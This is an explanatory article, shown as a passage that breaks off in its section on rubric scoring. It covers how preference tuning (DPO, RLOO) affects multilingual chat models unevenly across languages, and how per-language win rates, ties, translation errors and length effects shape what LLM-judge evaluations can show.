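# Uneven gains across languages in preference tuning of multilingual chat models, and how per-language win rates are measured

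## How preference tuning works in a chat model that serves many languages

Preference tuning is the stage of training in which a chat model learns from comparisons between answers. A person, or another model standing in for one, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely. Developers usually start this stage after the model can already follow instructions. They tune a multilingual chat model in several languages at once, and all the languages share a single set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The average quality of the answers usually rises, but some languages gain much less than others, and some get worse.

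### From web text to a preferred answer

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In pretraining, developers fit these probabilities to a large body of text, much of it from the internet. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026).

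In one example prompt, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. A model that has only been pretrained may well continue with a second question or the rest of a forum page, since both are plausible continuations. To correct this, developers use instruction tuning. They collect prompts with good answers, written by people or a stronger model, and train the model to reproduce the answers. For the student's prompt, a good answer is a short apology with a reason and a new date. The resulting model is the starting point for preference tuning.

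Preference tuning adds a worse answer, which is rejected, to the prompt and the chosen answer. Together, the three make a preference pair. In the tutorial's example, the rejected answer tells the student to say they are busy and let the professor deal with it. If a student in Ankara asks the same question in Turkish, the reply must also use either a formal or an informal "you", and an English pair contains no information about that choice.

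Many recent models are also trained on mathematics and coding problems, with a program checking their answers and no preferences involved. This has not made preference tuning redundant. DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, on such checks alone, and it mixed languages in its answers. Zeng and colleagues report that DeepSeek ended the training of its successor, R1, with instruction and preference tuning to improve the model's language.

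### Scores from comparisons

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the higher the better. Developers fit it to preference pairs with the help of the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and turns two scores into the probability of a choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ maps any difference in scores to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the polite reply scores 2.0 and the rude one 0.5. The difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the formula predicts that people will choose the polite reply about 82 percent of the time. Equal scores give 0.5. Developers train the reward model by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. This loss is about 0.20 in the example, and would be about 1.70 if the two scores were swapped.

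Only the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt matters. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding to the reward any quantity that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model under that reward. A score of 2.0 for a Hindi answer and 1.0 for a French answer to a different prompt therefore do not show that the Hindi answer is better.

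The formula also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Pooled preferences can violate this even when each person's preferences are consistent. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three people each rank three answers, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The example doesn't involve language, but it may be relevant to a developer who pools judgments from people in many countries.

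### Direct Preference Optimization

Most preference tuning pursues the same goal, which is to raise the reward without letting the model stray too far from where it began. Write p(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer y, and p₀(y) for the probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting model. Training then maximizes the average of

R(y) = r(y) − β log [p(y) / p₀(y)]

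The second term is a penalty that grows as the model makes an answer more probable than it was before tuning, and β sets its size. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) calls the penalty crucial because the model's text loses coherence without it. The penalty also keeps the model producing the kinds of answers that the reward model scores accurately.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reaches this goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward r, the best model under the penalty is p(y) = p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z. Rearranged, this gives the reward in terms of the model, r(y) = β log [p(y) / p₀(y)] + β log Z. The quantity Z is a sum over every possible answer and far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a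 loss that needs only the pair and the two models:

loss = −log σ( β log [p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)] − β log [p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)] )

The first logarithm measures how much more probable the chosen answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The loss falls as the gap between them widens. Before the first training step the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss drops to 0.41 when β is 0.5, but only to 0.63 when β is 0.1. A small β therefore lets the model move far from its starting point before the loss flattens out. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly, and removing this weighting could make the model degenerate.

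### REINFORCE Leave-One-Out

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) keeps the reward model and uses it throughout training. At each step the current model generates k answers to a prompt. The reward model scores them, and subtracting the penalty gives each answer its value R. The algorithm compares each R with the average of the other k − 1, then makes the answers above that average more probable and the answers below it less so. In symbols, the direction of the update is

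(1/k) Σᵢ [ R(yᵢ) − (1/(k−1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ R(yⱼ) ] ∇ log p(yᵢ)

where ∇ log p(yᵢ) is the change in the parameters that most quickly raises the probability of answer yᵢ. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, the fullest experiment on preference tuning across languages discussed here, set k to 2. Two answers worth 2.0 and 0.5 then receive weights of +1.5 and −1.5, so every step is again a comparison between two answers, this time the model's own.

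In a multilingual model, the subtraction has the useful side effect of cancelling any constant error in the scores for one language, such as a reward model scoring every Hindi answer one point too low. It does not correct the scores if the reward model ranks Hindi answers in the wrong order.

DPO trains on pairs of answers collected before training starts, often generated by other models. Dang and colleagues started with Aya 23 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model for 23 languages, but the answers in its DPO pairs came from two other models, Command and Command R+. Such pairs may never contain the mistakes Aya typically makes in Hindi. RLOO instead uses the answers the model itself generates during training, including any mistakes.

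Training on fixed pairs can also leave the probabilities of some answers unconstrained. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case with three possible answers, in which the reference model gives the first two a probability of one half each and the third zero. The only preference pair ranks the first above the second. A model that gives the second answer zero probability reaches the lowest possible DPO loss, even if it gives 90 percent to the third answer, which the data don't cover. Optimizing an explicit reward under the penalty cannot produce such a model, because giving any probability to an answer that the reference model never gives incurs an infinite penalty.

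Early results conflicted on whether the difference matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO, an older method that, like RLOO, trains on fresh answers, with models of up to six billion parameters. Ahmadian and colleagues found RLOO better than both on English summarization and dialogue. DPO still takes less memory and compute, because it doesn't need a reward model in memory or generate answers during training. In the 23-language experiment, the same reward model ranked the DPO pairs and scored the RLOO answers, so the source of the preferences cannot explain a difference between the two methods there.

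### Resource level and the supply of preference data

Both methods need data in each language, and the amount available varies enormously between languages. This amount is usually called a language's resource level. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) defines resource level by the number of tokens a language has in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and sorts the 101 languages of a grammar benchmark into four tiers.

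| Tier | Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super high | more than 100 billion | 7 | English, Russian, Spanish |
| High | 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | Portuguese, Dutch, Turkish |
| Mid | 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | Gujarati, Welsh, Breton |
| Low or zero | 10 million or fewer | 36 | Abkhaz, Gothic, Nheengatu |

Web text stands in for training data here, because none of the developers of the tested models has released theirs. Papers also differ in which languages they call low-resource. This table classes Turkish and Portuguese as high-resource, whereas Dang and colleagues describe a set of English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese as a mixture of higher and lower resource languages. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) gives Romanian as an example of low resource availability. A "low-resource"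 result may therefore concern a language with billions of tokens of web text.

A language can have plenty of text but few preference pairs. French is a major written language, yet it accounts for 1.5 percent of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large open collection of chats, according to Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*. The paper describes a rare exception to this shortage, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous models and vote, which had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Earlier Indonesian datasets included no human preference annotations, according to *IndoPref* (2025), which presents a new set of preference pairs in the language.

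The main obstacle is cost, because people who can judge answers well charge for their time, and a developer with 23 languages has to find them for each one. English already has abundant preference pairs and machine translation is cheap, so most developers translate English pairs or have models write and rank the answers, and often they do both. *CONGRAD* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) observes that most synthetic preference data starts out in English and is then translated, and *CM-Align* (2025) adds that translation errors are hard to avoid. Dang and colleagues translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 languages, had two models answer them, and used a reward model to choose the better answer. No speaker of any of the 22 languages ranked the answers. This dataset and several others like it have never been public, as *CAPO* (2025) points out, so outsiders cannot easily inspect them.

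### One average over many languages

With pairs in every language, the simplest way to train is to compute the DPO loss for each language separately and minimize the mean. Li and colleagues write the objective for n languages as

mean loss = (1/n) · (loss in language 1 + … + loss in language n)

Each language is in effect a separate task, and the tasks share all their parameters. An update that helps one may hurt another. Take three invented languages, Arvan, Belic and Corish:

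| | Loss before tuning | Loss after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Arvan | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Belic | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Corish | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.69 | 0.57 |

All three losses start at 0.69, as the DPO loss always does, however well the starting model handles the language. The mean then falls by 0.12, so the training has worked by the standard of the objective. In Corish, however, the loss rises to 0.80. This corresponds to a probability of about 0.45 for the chosen answer, so on a typical Corish pair the model has shifted toward the answer marked as worse in the data.

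Weighting the languages equally, as this formula does, is a choice. A developer who pools all the pairs weights each language by its number of pairs. If Arvan supplied 80 percent of the pairs and the other two languages 10 percent each, the same three results would give a pooled loss of 0.45, and the setback in Corish would be even harder to notice. Dang and colleagues avoided this in their 23-language mixtures by using about the same number of prompts for every language.

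Developers seldom publish these losses. They instead report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a language model acting as judge prefers the tuned model's answer to a comparison model's. Like an average loss, an average win rate can hide differences between languages. The best model in the 23-language experiment beat its starting model on 54.4 percent of prompts, averaged over all the languages. That average could come from modest improvements in every language, or from large gains in some and declines in others, so it doesn't show which languages' users get better answers.

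## How a per-language win rate is measured

A per-language win rate comes from comparing two models' answers to the same prompt, for a few hundred prompts in each language. Comparing a tuned model with its starting model shows what preference tuning changed in that language. A language model is usually the only affordable judge for thousands of answers in dozens of languages, though it may not judge all languages equally well.

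### From a prompt to a verdict

In their 23-language experiment, Dang and colleagues used 200 test prompts per language from the Aya evaluation suite, a public set of open-ended prompts. This gave 4,600 comparisons for each version of the model. In each comparison, both models generated one answer of at most 512 tokens. They chose tokens partly at random, so a second run would produce different answers and a slightly different win rate. Models tend to split words into more tokens in languages they support poorly, so answers in those languages may reach the 512-token limit after less text.

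The program then puts the prompt and the two answers, labeled A and B, into a fixed template and sends it to the judge, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. The program picks at random which model's answer comes first, because a judge may tend to favor the first answer, and a fixed order would then consistently help one model.

Dang and colleagues tell the judge which language the answers should be in and ask it to choose the better, or "least wrong", of the two. A good answer should be in that language, do what the prompt requests, make sense factually and semantically, and be grammatical and fluent. The judge first writes one sentence comparing the answers, then names A or B, or declares a tie if they are equally good or equally bad. It has no reference answer, and the instructions don't rank the four criteria. A fluent Hindi answer with a factual error could therefore win or lose against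 a clumsy but accurate one, and the judge could decide similar cases differently in Dutch.

One prompt in the suite is a request for a short paragraph on why a person should not keep both a cat and a bird. Suppose that, in Turkish, the starting model writes two good sentences about cats hunting birds and then switches to advice on cat food, while the tuned model stays on the subject. The program happens to show the starting model's answer as A. The judge writes that B answers the request more directly, and picks B. The program looks up which model wrote B and records a win for the tuned model. If the tuned model had written an equally good paragraph in English, it would have broken the first rule and probably lost.

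Dang and colleagues chose a judge other than the reward model that had labeled their training data, because a model trained on one scorer's preferences can get scores from that scorer that overstate its quality.

### Ties and the win-minus-loss margin

Suppose the Turkish test had ten prompts, and the tuned model won four, tied three and lost three. Its win rate is 40 percent and its loss rate is 30 percent, so its win-minus-loss margin is +10 percentage points. By this measure tuning helped, even though the win rate is below 50 percent.

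If W, T and L are the percentages of wins, ties and losses, they add up to 100, and the margin W − L is positive whenever

W > (100 − T) / 2

With 30 percent ties, the break-even win rate is 35 percent. A win rate above 50 always means more wins than losses, but one below 50 can mean either. Four languages from one of the RLOO runs by Dang and colleagues show how much the ties matter:

| Language | Win (%) | Tie (%) | Loss (%) | Margin (points) |
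|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 49.5 | 12.5 | 38.0 | +11.5 |
| French | 49.5 | 8.0 | 42.5 | +7.0 |
| Ukrainian | 50.0 | 14.0 | 36.0 | +14.0 |
| Polish | 52.5 | 5.5 | 42.0 | +10.5 |

The Arabic row represents 99 wins, 25 ties and 76 losses. French has the same win rate but a clearly smaller margin. Polish has a higher win rate than Ukrainian but a smaller margin, so ranking languages by win rate can give a different order than ranking them by margin. A DPO run in the same experiment won 39.5 percent of the Spanish contests and lost 50.0 percent, a margin of −10.5 that would not become a gain even if every tie counted as a win.

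Averages can be misread in the same way. DPO on English data alone gave an average win rate of 43.3 percent and a loss rate of 40.6 percent over the 23 languages, a small gain of 2.7 points. Without the loss rate, this looks like a failure because the win rate is below 50 percent. Dang and colleagues print the margin next to the win rate for this reason, although their abstract gives only win rates.

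Some evaluations instead count each tie as half a win. The win rate is then 50 plus half the margin, so Arabic's would be 55.75 percent. Anyone who compares win rates from two papers has to know which convention each follows.

Very different results can give the same margin. Ten wins, no losses and 90 ties give a margin of +10, and so do 55 wins and 45 losses. In the first case, tuning hardly changed the answers, or changed them in ways that didn't affect the judge's verdict. In the second, it changed nearly all of them, often for the worse. Neither the margin nor the win rate measures how strongly the judge preferred an answer, so a narrow win counts as much as a decisive one.

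### The Aya evaluation suite

*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) introduced the suite because few multilingual tests covered open-ended requests such as brainstorming or planning. Most tested whether a model could classify a text or pick an option. The suite has three parts, and the parts that people worked on most cover the fewest languages.

The speaker-written part has 250 prompts in each of seven languages: English, Portuguese, Simplified Chinese, Standard Arabic, Telugu, Turkish and Yoruba. They come from a larger dataset of prompts and answers that volunteers, encouraged to draw on their own culture, literature and history, wrote in languages they speak fluently. Singh and colleagues considered only languages with at least 2,000 of these contributions, chose seven that differ in resource level, script and language family, and picked the prompts at random. Because the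 prompts were written separately in each language, they are natural, but they also differ from one language to another. A model may therefore do better in Turkish than in Telugu only because the Turkish prompts were easier.

The machine-translated part has the same 200 prompts in every language. They come from Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 English examples written by employees of the software company Databricks. Singh and colleagues sampled 500 prompts across Dolly's task categories, and two reviewers removed those that relied on local knowledge, with a third settling disagreements. The reviewers removed a question about which Australian coast a list of cities lies on and another about why American football is called football. They kept "Is art useless?" and also kept a question about a Danish ministry, because its prompt includes a text with the answer. NLLB, an open translation model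 from Meta, then translated the final 200 into 101 languages.

Machine translation can ruin a prompt. One Dolly question asks which is a species of fish, "Bleak or Weary". The bleak is a small river fish, but in NLLB's Spanish translation the options mean "discouraged" and "tired". For the third part of the suite, professional annotators corrected the translations in six languages (Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish). In the Spanish version of this question, they replaced the word for "discouraged" with the name of the fish. The corrected question still differs from the English one, which is tricky only because both options look like adjectives, whereas one of the Spanish options is now plainly a fish.

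In the 23-language experiment, English had the original prompts, five languages had corrected translations, and the other 17 had NLLB's unedited output. The experiment therefore compares gains across languages whose test prompts differ in quality. Singh and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses the machine-translated prompts also report results on the corrected or speaker-written ones. Dang and colleagues did not use the speaker-written prompts, which cover five of the 23 languages.

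The reviewers had a good reason to leave out culturally specific prompts. A question about football has different correct answers in different countries, so a test that includes it doesn't measure the same thing in every language. But the reviewers only removed American and other local references, and added nothing from elsewhere. The remaining prompts are requests that occurred to the staff of an American company and seemed to make sense in other countries.

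Telugu schools teach a traditional form of verse called the Sathakam, which chatbots handle badly, according to Singh and colleagues. Preference tuning could make a model worse at helping Telugu speakers with this verse even as it improves on all 200 Dolly prompts. The test would probably also miss the loss if tuning pulled the answers in every language toward the same English-flavored style.

### Longer and harder tests

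Two other translated test sets appear often in work on multilingual preference tuning. One is m-ArenaHard, which Dang, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Aya Expanse* along with a newer family of models for the same 23 languages. It contains 500 English prompts from Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult requests chosen to separate strong models from weak ones, and Google Translate's versions of those prompts in 22 other languages. The English benchmark compares every model's answers with stored answers from an early GPT-4. *Aya Expanse* instead compares two models' answers directly, with GPT-4o as the judge.

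AlpacaEval is a broader set of 805 questions drawn from five datasets. In *Language Chain in Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a multilingual version from earlier work to test preference tuning in Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. A version of GPT-5 judged each tuned model's answers against those of an instruction-tuned model without preference tuning.

| Test set | Prompts per language | Languages | Kind of prompt | Translation |
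|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya, speaker-written | 250 | 7 | volunteers' own questions | none |
| Aya, machine-translated Dolly | 200 | 101, plus English | general, without local references | NLLB |
| Aya, corrected Dolly | 200 | 6 | the same as above | NLLB, then professional correction |
| m-ArenaHard | 500 | 23 | difficult, often technical | Google Translate |
| Multilingual AlpacaEval | 805 | 5, in Lee and colleagues | varied instructions | from earlier work |

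A single prompt changes the win rate by half a percentage point in a set of 200 prompts and by about an eighth of a point in a set of 805, so chance affects the win rate less in larger sets.

Win rates also depend on how difficult the prompts are. In the Aya Expanse report, Dang and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter model with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It won 83.9 percent of comparisons on the Dolly prompts but only 70.6 percent on m-ArenaHard. Their larger model's win rate against Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B fell from 89.9 to 76.6 percent. They attribute these gaps to the easier Dolly prompts and to their own training data, which included other prompts from Dolly. A developer who trains on Dolly can therefore expect an inflated win rate on the Dolly part of the Aya suite, even when, as here, the 200 test prompts are kept out of training. The choice of judge also affects the results. The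 Aya models' win rates rose by up to 10 points when the smaller GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o.

Results on m-ArenaHard can vary widely by language. In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) compared the smaller Aya Expanse model with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and found that Aya won by an average of 49 points. It won by 93 points in Hebrew but lost by 21 in English.

### Length control

Judges tend to favor longer answers, and preference tuning often makes answers longer. A win rate may then go up because the model has become wordier. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate is an attempt to remove this effect. It relies on a regression, a formula fitted to all the verdicts, which predicts the chance of a win from the two models, the difficulty of the prompt and the difference in length. Without the term for difficulty, it has the form

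P(win) = σ(a + b · d)

where σ is the function that turned score differences into probabilities in the Bradley-Terry formula, d measures how much longer the tuned model's answer is, b is the judge's taste for length, and a is the advantage that remains between answers of equal length. To get the length-controlled rate, one sets d to zero. If a is 0.2, b is 0.4 and the tuned model's answers are typically one unit longer, the raw win rate is about σ(0.6), or 65 percent. With d at zero it drops to σ(0.2), or 55 percent.

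The accuracy of the length correction depends on the regression behind it. A longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more, and it is hard to separate useful detail from padding with a formula.

Lee and colleagues report raw and length-controlled win rates for three models, three training methods and five languages. In these 45 pairs, the two rates differ by at most about 2.5 points, and length control never moves a result across 50 percent. It can still change a comparison between languages. After DPO, Mistral 7B had a raw win rate of 58.5 percent in Indonesian and 56.1 percent in Chinese. With length control, the rates were 56.0 and 55.7 percent, so the gap shrank from 2.4 points to 0.3.

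Dang and colleagues did not apply length control in the 23-language experiment, but they reported average lengths for a second test, in which the models summarized news articles in 15 languages. The starting model's summaries averaged 138 tokens, the best RLOO model's 171 and the best DPO model's 234. RLOO had a higher win rate than DPO, 70.7 percent against 56.7 percent, so a preference for longer summaries cannot explain its lead. Such a preference could explain a little of RLOO's gain over the starting model, whose summaries were about a fifth shorter. These lengths are averaged over all the languages, so we can't tell from them whether tuning lengthened the summaries more in some languages than in others.

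### Errors in translated test prompts

The evidence is mixed on whether translation errors cancel out when both models receive the same faulty prompt. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied benchmarks with fixed correct answers, which the commercial service DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. In one French item, the translation of "wrong" turned a moral judgment into a factual one. In a Danish item, a shorter stopping distance became a shorter stopping time.

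Four language models marked the translation errors, and the researchers then estimated how an error affected a model's chance of answering correctly, taking into account whether the model had solved the English original. An error was associated with a drop of about 6 to 8 percentage points. GPT-5.2, the annotator that agreed best with professional linguists, found at least one error in 63 percent of the translated cases, which implies an overall loss of about 4.3 points. Yet removing the estimated effect of the errors from each model's score hardly changed the ranking of the eight models.

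This suggests that mistranslation lowers every model's score by a similar amount. But the study is correlational, and it uses questions with right and wrong answers, whereas a judge of open-ended answers must choose between two responses to a garbled request.

Kreutzer and colleagues tested that situation directly. They translated the speaker-written Aya prompts in Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Turkish into another language and back, then compared Aya Expanse 8B with Google's Gemma 2 9B on both versions. The two versions were in the same language and should have meant the same, so any change in the result came from the wording. Most of the translations shifted the result in Aya's favor. In the paper's main figures, Aya's margin rose from 18 to 32 points, with Chinese and Turkish affected most.

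A rise of 14 points matches the paper's result for only one of the four translators, Aya Expanse 32B, which is a larger version of the model that benefited. The average rise was 6 points with NLLB, 5 with Cohere's Command A and 2 with Google Translate, and some of the changes in individual languages were too small to distinguish from chance. Translating prompts twice may also distort them more than the single translation used to make an ordinary test set. Still, the experiment shows that translated prompts can favor one model. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that Aya handles odd phrasing better because its training data included so much translated text.

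The 23-language experiment may have the same problem. Dang and colleagues translated their training prompts with NLLB, the same system used to translate the test prompts. Part of the measured gain could therefore come from training on NLLB's phrasing, which would be of little help to people who type their own questions. Nobody has measured how large this part is.

Translation errors can also make equal gains look uneven. Suppose tuning produces a true margin of 20 points in two languages, but a quarter of the test prompts in one of them make no sense. Those prompts have no good answer, so the judge's verdicts on them should split about evenly or end in ties, and the measured margin in that language would fall to 15 points. Since machine translation is often worst for languages with little data, this error would tend to understate gains in the languages developers already worry about most.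 Familiarity with translated text has the opposite effect, and the net effect may differ from one language to the next.

### Test sets in use in 2026

Most of the multilingual tests that several developers report have an established scoring method. Kreutzer and colleagues surveyed model releases and found that the most popular tests of generated text were for translation, school mathematics and summarization. Developers varied much more in how they tested open-ended chat, and most of the test sets in the survey had fewer than 500 prompts per language.

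Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Aya*, extended the translated Dolly and Arena-Hard prompts to 66 languages to test a small multilingual model. They left out Dolly prompts that annotators had flagged as nonsensical after translation. Their Arena-Hard prompts, from a newer version of the benchmark, include a lot of code, and an automatic quality check gave the translated coding questions much lower scores than the rest. The team therefore used a language model to separate the code from the surrounding text, retranslated only the text, and put the code back unchanged.

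They stopped computing win rates from these prompts because, they argue, small changes in style can flip a verdict and a win rate doesn't measure how good the winning answer is. During development, their model beat Google's Gemma 3 4B in over 90 percent of Welsh contests because it could write Welsh at all, regardless of quality. Instead, they had GPT-4.1 rate each answer from 1 to 7 on accuracy, instruction following, coherence and fluency, writing a reason before each rating. The score is the average of the four ratings, rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1. For example, ratings of 6, 5, 7 and 4 average 5.5, which gives a score of 0.75. A separate program checks whether the answer is in the language of the prompt.

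With ratings like these, a developer can see that Welsh is far behind English, but the judge may still be harsher in one language than in another. The ratings may also be too coarse to separate a tuned model from its starting model if both earn a 6 on most prompts. Researchers who compare training methods still use win rates. Lee and colleagues, for example, reported them in August 2026 for AlpacaEval and a multilingual Arena-Hard.

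Salamanca and colleagues test cultural knowledge separately, using short factual questions in 13 languages, such as what Algerian school cafeterias commonly serve. The Dolly reviewers would have removed such questions. For open-ended requests, however, both papers use prompts that originally came from English test sets, and neither uses the speaker-written part of the Aya suite.

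## The difference between a gain, a lead over a rival and good quality

Reports on multilingual models use win rates as evidence for three separate things. A gain is an improvement over the starting model, measured by the tuned model's win-minus-loss margin against it. A lead is an advantage over another developer's model, measured by the margin against that rival. Quality is how good the answers are for the person who asked. Comparing two models doesn't measure quality, because the better of two answers may still be bad, so somebody has to rate the answers against a stated standard.

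A developer who wants to know whether tuning worked in Korean needs the gain, and a Korean speaker choosing between two assistants needs the lead. Neither number measures whether the assistant's answers are good enough to trust on, for example, a question about a tax form.

### Leads over Gemma, Llama-3 and Mistral

In the 23-language experiment, Dang and colleagues also compared their RLOO-tuned Aya model with three open models of similar size. Averaged over the 23 languages, its win rate was 69.5 percent against Google's Gemma-1.1 7B, 72.4 percent against Meta's Llama-3 8B and 77.5 percent against Mistral 7B.

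Most of this advantage existed before preference tuning. The untuned Aya model already won 66.6 percent of its comparisons with Llama-3 and lost 29.4 percent, a margin of 37.2 points. Tuning raised the margin to 48.4 points, so it accounts for less than a quarter of the lead. The paper's abstract reports the win rates against the rivals alongside a 54.4 percent win rate against the starting model, but that number comes from a different training run, on five languages. The model that was tested against the rivals won 53.4 percent of its comparisons with the starting model and lost 37.0 percent, an average gain of 16.4 points.

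The margins of that run in five of the languages, in percentage points, were:

| Language | Against Gemma-1.1 | Against Llama-3 | Against Mistral | Against its starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +13.5 | −21.5 | −21.0 | +18.0 |
| French | +27.0 | −2.5 | +21.5 | +7.0 |
| Hindi | +32.0 | +62.5 | +91.5 | +36.0 |
| Korean | +32.5 | +81.5 | +78.0 | +10.5 |
| Greek | +79.0 | +68.0 | +96.5 | +8.0 |

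The average of 72.4 percent against Llama-3 includes a clear loss in English, a near draw in French and a very large win in Korean. Judging by the lead over Llama-3, Korean speakers seem to have benefited far more from the tuned model than English speakers. But compared with the starting model, the tuned model gained more in English than in Korean. With 200 prompts per language, chance could easily produce the 7.5-point difference between the two gains, but not the 103-point difference between the two leads.

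Across all 23 languages, the correlation between the lead over Llama-3 and the gain is about 0.14, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Chance variation in the gains would weaken any correlation, so the true correlation may be somewhat stronger. Even so, readers can tell very little from the leads alone about where tuning helped most.

The comparisons with Mistral are the most lopsided. In English, the tuned Aya model won 73 of 200, tied 12 and lost 115. In Greek, it won 194, tied 5 and lost 1.

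### How a rival's weakness becomes a lead

In each row of the table, the first three columns compare the same Aya model with different rivals. Its Korean margin is 49 points larger against Llama-3 than against Gemma. A difference that large must come mainly from the rivals, because Llama-3 was much weaker than Gemma in Korean, though stronger in English.

When Meta announced Llama-3 in 2024, it said that just over 5 percent of the pretraining data was non-English and that it did not expect the model to perform as well in other languages as in English. According to a footnote in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta intended the 8B model for use in English at the time. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three rivals is explicitly claimed to support many languages, but point out that people use them in many languages.

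Some of the rivals' losses probably came from answering in the wrong language. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) tested models in 15 languages and found that Llama and Mistral chat models were especially prone to this. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama-3 8B often switched language from one line to the next, mostly into English. Under the judge's rules, an English reply to a Korean prompt had little chance of winning. Dang and colleagues don't report how many contests were decided this way. Such wins matter a great deal to someone who reads only Korean, but they are better evidence of Llama-3's weakness than of how well Aya writes Korean.

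Developers sometimes track a model's gains by its lead over a rival. In the Aya Expanse report, Dang and colleagues measured stages of training by the change in win rate against one fixed rival, Google's Gemma 2 9B, and found that preference training added 7.1 points. This makes the stages comparable, but the size of each measured gain depends on the rival. In the 23-language experiment, the same tuning raised the average margin by 10.5 points against Gemma-1.1 and by 16.4 against Mistral.

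The size of a lead also limits how much further tuning can add to it. In Greek, where the model already has 194 wins against Mistral, tuning could add at most six more even if it improved every answer, compared with up to 127 in English.

### Equal win rates with unequal answers

A model can have a large gain and a large lead over its rivals in a language in which it still scores much lower on knowledge questions than it does in English. In the table, the gain in Hindi is twice as large as in English, and the leads over Llama-3 and Mistral are huge. On a translated set of multiple-choice exam questions, where guessing would score 25 percent, the tuned model got 39.8 percent right in Hindi and 54.0 percent in English, compared with 39.7 and 54.6 percent before tuning. The exam tests knowledge, which is only part of what makes a good answer, and translation errors may explain some of the Hindi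 shortfall.

In an invented example with two languages, Dorvan and Elish, speakers grade the starting model's answers to 100 prompts and then the tuned model's. Grades 1 and 2 are failures, 3 is a pass, 4 is good and 5 is excellent.

| | Dorvan | Elish |
|---|---|---|
| Grades before tuning | 80 fours, 20 fives | 80 ones, 20 twos |
| Grades after tuning | 50 fours, 50 fives | 50 ones, 50 twos |
| Wins, ties and losses | 45, 40, 15 | 45, 40, 15 |
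| Mean grade | 4.2, then 4.5 | 1.2, then 1.5 |

Both languages have a win rate of 45 percent and a gain of 30 points. Dorvan speakers already had good answers and now have slightly better ones, while every answer in Elish is still a failure. An Elish-speaking parent who asks how much fever medicine to give a child may now get a readable answer with the wrong dose, where the starting model produced gibberish. A judge told to pick the "least wrong" answer would probably count the readable one as a win.

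The same 45 percent win rate could also come from a large improvement. If each of the 45 wins in Elish had raised an answer from a 1 to a 4, tuning would have made a useless assistant useful almost half the time.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows what is missing. Suppose that q measures quality on a scale that means the same in every language. Leaving ties aside, the chance of a win in one language is then roughly

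P(win) = σ( s · (q_tuned − q_comparison) )

where s reflects how closely the judge's verdicts follow quality in that language. In this formula, a rise from 1.2 to 1.5 looks the same as a rise from 4.2 to 4.5. The multiplier s can differ between languages too. For a quality difference of 1, the win rate is 73 percent if s is 1 and 88 percent if s is 2. Erratic verdicts or garbled test prompts in a language would lower s there, and the win rate alone cannot separate a small s from a small improvement.

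Win rates in different languages therefore have no common zero point or unit. Margins of +18.0 in English and +10.5 in Korean show that the judge preferred the tuned answers more often in English, but not that English answers improved more. The zero point differs even when the rival is the same everywhere, because the rival's quality varies by language. The direction of a gain is easier to interpret. If a margin is positive by more than chance would explain, the judge found the tuned answers better in that language.

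### Scoring answers on a rubric

Raters can measure quality more directly by grading each answer against a rubric, a written description of what each grade requires. Salamanca and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade answers from their small multilingual model. For *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) instead recruited native speakers of 47 language varieties, including Hindi written in Latin letters and four kinds of English.

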